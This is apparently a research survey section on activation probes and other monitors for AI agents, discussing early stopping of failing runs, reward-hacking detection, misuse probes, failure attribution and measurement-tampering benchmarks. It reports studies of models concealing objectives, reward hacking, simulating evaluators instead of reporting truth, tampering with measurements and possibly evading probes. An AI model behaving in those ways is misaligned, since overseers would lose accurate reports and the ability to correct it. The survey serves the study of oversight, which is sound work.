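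Training can make a model's answers to follow-up questions more honest. In *Spilling the Beans* (2025), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to admit its factual mistakes when asked. The model then tended to confess hidden objectives it had pursued in other tasks, even under pressure to conceal them. An overseer could try the same training on completion reports. The overseer would need to test it separately on failures the agent had noticed and failures it had missed, because an agent can admit a failure only if it noticed the failure during the task or finds it when asked.

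## How useful are probes for monitoring agents at work?

An overseer who can't rely on an agent's own report could use a probe to stop runs that are going to fail, to choose which finished runs to review, or to find the step where a failed run went wrong. A probe can be good at one of these jobs and bad at another, mainly because false alarms do more harm in some of them.

### Stopping a run that will fail

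Ruan and colleagues built a monitor that checks an agent after each of its first six rounds of interaction. At each check, a linear probe computes a failure score from the hidden state at the last token of the agent's latest action. If the score is above the threshold for that check, the monitor ends the run.

The user sets the share of eventually successful runs that must pass every gate, such as 90 percent. If each of the six gates passed 90 percent of these runs, together they could stop far more than a tenth. The combined loss also depends on whether the gates stop the same runs, so two gates that each pass 98 percent can together pass anything from 96 to 98 percent. The researchers therefore gave each gate its own limit and searched all 46,656 combinations of limits. They set the thresholds on a fifth of the tasks, chose the combination that saved the most tokens on another fifth, and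 measured the results on the rest. To allow for luck in the search, they required the chosen combination to keep two percentage points more of the successful runs than the target.

The table shows the percentage of tokens saved in TextCraft, a text-based crafting game, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. Each row covers 800 runs.

| Environment and agent | Best single gate, 90% of successes kept | Six gates, 90% kept | Six gates, 95% kept |
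|---|---|---|---|
| TextCraft, Qwen-2.5-7B | 40.1 | 60.2 | 45.0 |
| TextCraft, Llama-3.2-3B | 22.0 | 34.7 | 17.2 |
| TextCraft, Qwen3-1.7B | 29.9 | 47.3 | 26.8 |
| WebShop, Qwen-2.5-7B | 19.2 | 35.9 | 20.6 |
| WebShop, Llama-3.2-3B | 2.8 | 24.7 | 13.6 |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B | 8.3 | 54.9 | 41.5 |

Using several gates helps most when the signal appears late. In TextCraft, the probe's AUROC after one round was 0.86 for Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.81 for Qwen3-1.7B. In WebShop, the probe's AUROC for Qwen3-1.7B was only 0.59 after one round but rose to 0.90 after three. At the 95 percent target, the probe saved 41.6 percent of that agent's tokens, while a monitor that used only simple behavioural signs, such as message length and error words, saved 9.9 percent.

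These AUROCs come from new tasks, but they pool runs of different tasks, and the study reports no within-task figure. Task difficulty could still explain the results, even with the limit on lost successes. In section five's example, an agent solves an easy task nine times out of ten and a hard one once out of ten. A monitor that ended every attempt at the hard task would stop half of all runs and keep nine of the ten successes, which exactly meets a 90 percent target. It wouldn't need to distinguish between attempts at the same task, and the agent would never solve the hard one.

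Keeping 90 percent of successes while using 40 percent of the tokens still more than doubles the successes per token. But someone who wants many different tasks solved might gain little, since early stopping helped in the coding replays only when the within-task AUROC was at least 0.84. Ruan and colleagues measured the tokens saved but didn't test what an agent could achieve by spending them on other attempts.

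A strict target also requires a lot of data. Suppose a monitor really keeps only a share $\rho$ of successes. The chance that it keeps all of $n$ new successful runs is $\rho^n$, so to rule this out with 95 percent confidence, $\rho^n$ has to be 0.05 or less. Even a monitor that loses no successes in the test can therefore only guarantee a share of

$$\rho = 0.05^{1/n}.$$

With 114 successes the guarantee is about 97.4 percent, and a 99 percent guarantee requires 299 successes. If the agent succeeds half the time, the final check alone takes about 600 runs. Collecting data to build the monitor also uses tokens. A monitor that saves 45 percent of tokens has to be used on about 1,800 runs to save as many as 800 training runs consumed, even if the monitoring itself uses none. Like the conformal thresholds for robots, the guarantee holds only while new runs resemble the old ones.

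### Choosing finished runs for review

The savings also depend on how often the agent fails. Ruan and colleagues tried their monitor in a household simulator where the two agents failed in 48 and 78 percent of runs, but a company would probably deploy an agent that fails much less often. Suppose an agent fails in 5 percent of 1,000 runs, and a monitor catches 80 percent of the failures and raises a false alarm on 10 percent of the successes:

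| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Succeeded | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 alarms are correct, or about 30 percent. Stopping flagged runs halfway through would save about 7 percent of the tokens but lose 10 percent of the successes, so the monitor is a poor way to decide which runs to stop. It would be very useful to a reviewer, though, who would find 80 percent of the failures by reading the 13.5 percent of runs it flags. Among runs chosen at random, only one in 20 would be a failure.

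When failures are rare, reducing false alarms raises the share of alarms that are correct more than catching more failures does. With a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, about 40 of 50 alarms would be correct. If the monitor instead caught every failure but kept its 10 percent false-alarm rate, 50 of 145 alarms would be correct.

An overseer would want to review runs that involve reward hacking. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, tried to detect it while a model was still writing its answer. They fine-tuned two versions of each of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, one on ordinary instructions and one on examples of reward hacking. They then passed the models' hidden states through a sparse autoencoder and trained a classifier on the output to tell which version had produced each state. The monitor averages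 the classifier's probability for the reward-hacking version over all the tokens of an answer and over several layers, and flags the answer if the average is at least 0.5.

The researchers tested the monitor on new versions of the models, trained on data with 5 to 90 percent hacking examples. They treated GPT-4o's judgments of the answers as correct. The monitor's F1 score ranged from 0.76 to 0.95, so it also worked on models it hadn't been trained on.

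However, the classifier's labels recorded which version of the model wrote each answer, not whether the answer was a hack, so it may have learned to recognise the effects of the fine-tuning in general rather than hacks specifically. The F1 score doesn't rule this out, because a monitor that flagged every answer would also score well if most answers were hacks. A stronger test would compare hacked and honest answers from the same model to similar prompts.

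The timing of the signal also varied between models. When the models reasoned before answering, the average score started high and fell for Llama, but rose towards the end for Qwen. A monitor that used only the first few hundred tokens might work for one model and miss hacks by the other. The experiment used single answers, so it's unclear how well the monitor would work on an agent's long series of actions, most of which may be honest even if one is a hack.

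### Probes in production

Companies already use probes on deployed models, but the published systems detect people misusing a model, not agents failing at their tasks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes work at Google DeepMind on detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. The findings informed the probes that Google now runs on user-facing versions of Gemini.

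Probes are attractive mainly because they cost little to run. The model computes its hidden states anyway, so a probe adds very little computation. The best probes classified requests about as well as a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

But probes trained on short inputs did badly on long ones, which matters for agents because their transcripts are long. A simple probe averages its score over all tokens:

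$$f = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w \cdot x_j,$$

where $x_j$ is the hidden state at token $j$. Suppose 50 tokens each score 10 and all the others score 0. In a 500-token input the average is 1, but in a 100,000-token input it is 0.005. One of Kramár and colleagues' alternatives, MultiMax, scores each token in several learned ways, takes the highest score for each and adds them up, so harmless text doesn't dilute a short harmful passage. This worked better than averaging on long inputs. An agent that makes one serious mistake in hundreds of steps presents the same problem, although the researchers didn't test that case.

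They also combined the probe with a language model, using the probe's score alone when it was very high or very low and the language model for the cases in between. Sending 8 percent of cases to the language model gave a lower error rate than either method alone, though the margin of error was wide. In the invented example above, a similar second check on the 135 flagged runs could remove many of the 95 false alarms.

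Anthropic has also developed probes against misuse. They use all layers and both the request and the reply, while Google DeepMind's use one layer and only the request, according to the research digest *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026*. The digest notes that both systems target misuse and that neither addresses a model that learns to evade its probe during reinforcement learning. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (November 2026) still lists evasion by the monitored model as an open question. A language model produced the study's labels, so the probes could inherit that model's mistakes.

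Anthropic also monitors misuse without a probe. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), Claude gets a short instruction after each reply to assess whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation. At a 1 percent false-alarm rate, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78 percent of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94 percent of the high-priority ones. Harms that the stronger classifier missed aren't counted in this comparison. The method also assumes that Claude answers honestly, which is a safer assumption when it is assessing a user's request than when it is assessing its own work.

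Reading what a model writes may become less informative. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey gives this as a reason to develop monitors that read activations directly.

One such tool doesn't require anyone to decide in advance what to look for. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model together. One turns a hidden state into a written description, and the other rebuilds the hidden state from the description alone. Training rewards accurate rebuilding, so the description has to preserve information about the hidden state. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model represented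 that it was being tested but didn't write this in its output.

A description of the hidden state, such as "the test is still failing", could in principle expose a false report of success without needing labelled examples of failure. But the training doesn't directly reward faithful descriptions, and a fluent description may include details that the hidden state doesn't support.

### Finding the step that went wrong

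After a run has failed, an overseer may want to know which step caused the failure. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of using a language model to find that step. Both give the model transcripts of failed runs by teams of agents. The first asks the model to name the earliest decisive mistake. The second trains a linear probe on the model's hidden states, uses it to score the hidden state at the end of each step, and selects the step with the highest score. Because the model only read the transcripts, the results don't show whether the agents represented their own mistakes.

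The transcripts came from the Who&When benchmark. One part has short, automatically generated runs averaging nine steps, and the other has longer runs averaging 29. The reported percentages are consistent with test sets of 63 short and 28 long transcripts. The table gives the number of correct answers. For the two small models, the "asked" figure is the best result from three ways of asking.

| Model and method | Short runs (63) | Long runs (28) |
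|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, asked | 9 | 2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, probe | 30 | 8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, asked | 14 | 2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, probe | 29 | 8 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, asked | 33 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, asked | 29 | 11 |

Probes did much better than asking the same small model. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models contain information about the mistake that doesn't appear in their answers. That is plausible, but the probe was trained on labelled mistakes and the prompts didn't include any. The probe may have learned that mistakes tend to follow certain kinds of step. A classifier trained on the text could learn that too, but the researchers compared the probes only with prompting. They also tried probes at dozens of places in each network, and if they used the test transcripts to choose the best place, the scores would be too high.

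To get the information into the model's answer, the researchers looked at attention heads, the parts of a network that move information between tokens. Some heads attended most strongly to the mistaken step, and others strongly influenced which step number the model wrote. The researchers took a vote among the first group and used the result to adjust the second. This raised Llama 3.2 3B from 14 to 22 correct answers on short runs and from 2 to 7 on long ones. The improvement supports the idea that the network was already processing relevant information, although finding the right heads also required labelled transcripts.

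The best commercial model named the right step in more transcripts than any probe on either set, with no training on the benchmark. It led by only three transcripts on each set, so the ranking is uncertain. But someone who can afford a frontier model has little reason to prefer a probe on a small one, especially since failed runs are few enough to justify an expensive check. A person would still have to check the commercial model's answers, because it named the right step in only about half of the short runs and two fifths of the long ones.

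### When nobody can check the outcome

All these monitors are trained on runs whose outcome or mistake someone can identify. A probe would be most valuable where nobody can, such as on a program too complex for reviewers and tests to check. Christiano, Cotra and Xu called this problem "eliciting latent knowledge" in a 2021 report. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) summarises their central distinction as one between a "direct translator", which reports what the model internally represents, and a "human simulator", which reports what a person would conclude from the limited evidence available.

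*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model trained to judge whether code is correct, with labels from a human engineer. Even if every training label is right, the model can earn full reward either by predicting whether the code is correct or by predicting what the engineer would say. These two policies give different answers only on code whose bugs are too subtle for the engineer to find, and the training data contains no such code.

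Friedl and colleagues prove two results about this situation. First, if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, and the training method doesn't favour one fully capable agent over another, the method may produce an agent that simulates the evaluator. Second, if the evaluator's training mistakes follow a pattern that an agent can learn, every fully capable agent simulates the evaluator, because an honest agent loses reward whenever the evaluator is wrong.

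The theorem is about training a model through feedback on its behaviour, so it doesn't apply directly to fitting a probe on a fixed model, but a similar ambiguity arises. If the tests are always right on the training programs, a probe trained on programs labelled by their tests could learn either "this program works" or "this program will pass its tests", because both fit the labels equally well. It might help that a probe can use only what the hidden states already contain. If a model represents whether a program works, but not whether it will pass its tests or a reviewer will approve it, the probe can't learn to predict those instead. However, a model trained on test results or human approval would probably represent both.

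### Testing probes on corrupted measurements

Researchers can test for this problem by withholding from the detector outcomes that they know themselves. Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, built four text datasets in which several measurements indicate whether some outcome occurred. On a trusted set of easy cases, the measurements are always right. On the remaining, untrusted cases, they may have been tampered with, and the detector is not given the true outcomes.

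In the best-known example, a short program describes a vault that holds a diamond. Three measurements check the vault's shine, its hardness and its printed contents. In one tampered case, the program removes the diamond, leaves an equally hard rock, and rewrites the functions that report shine and contents. All three measurements then indicate that the diamond is safe.

The score is the AUROC for distinguishing real successes from fake ones, using only cases where every measurement is positive. An ordinary check of the measurements can't tell these cases apart. The ceiling is the score of a detector trained on the true outcomes.

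| Dataset | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Is the diamond still there? | Four methods clearly beat the simple baselines |
| Generated stories | Did the AI in the story reach its profit target? | The best method was well above the baselines but far from perfect |
| Text properties | Does a text meet a hidden condition? | The best method beat the baselines but stayed well below the ceiling |
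| Function correctness | Is the program right, or does it only pass its tests? | No method closed much of the gap to the ceiling |

The paper describes the four methods' performance on the diamond dataset as close to the ceiling in one place and well short of it in another.

The stories provide the clearest evidence for the worry about probes. Some probes trained on easy, trusted cases scored well below 0.5, which means they tended to rank fake successes above real ones. A probe trained on the true outcome was almost perfect, so that information was easy to read from the model, but the labels from easy cases led the other probes to learn something else.

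On both the stories and the text properties, the best method looked for tampering instead of success. If one measurement shows the diamond in place and another shows it missing, something has probably interfered. The researchers trained a probe to separate such contradictory cases from trusted ones, then applied it to cases where all the measurements agreed. The method needs several independent measurements and some tampering that only partly worked, because an agent that corrupts every measurement on its first attempt would leave no contradictions to train on.

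These results come from models with at most 7 billion parameters, and the one used for programs could hardly predict the test results. Current models may represent the true outcomes much better. The tampering was also written into the data, whereas an agent trained to get high scores might find subtler ways to tamper.

More recent evidence from related problems is mildly encouraging. *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* (2026) describes an experiment by Mallen and colleagues (2023), who fine-tuned language models to make systematic errors whenever a prompt contained the name "Bob". Probes in the middle layers could often still recover the right answer. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that truth probes generalise reasonably well from limited labels, and that the main difficulty is questions people can't verify.

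*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) comes closer to separating truth from human belief. A probe that separated false statements people believed in an earlier era from other falsehoods used a direction almost perpendicular to the truth probe's, so the model represented "people of that time believed this" separately from "this is true". But the truth probe learned from statements that people can check today, so the result can't show whether it would follow the truth or current belief where people today are wrong. Another limitation, according to the paper, is that truth probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is.

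*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* tries to avoid the problem by training a model under evaluators of different quality and telling it which one applies. When deployed, the model is told that its evaluator is ideal. This relies on the model generalizing beyond the evaluators it was trained under, which is again hard to verify.

Coding agents would allow a more realistic test. Beigi and colleagues used an incomplete test suite for training and a complete one to measure true success. Researchers could train a success probe only on simple programs where the two suites agree, then apply it to harder programs that pass the incomplete suite. If the probe ranked the programs that also pass the complete suite above those that fail it, it would be detecting something beyond the measurement that produced its labels.
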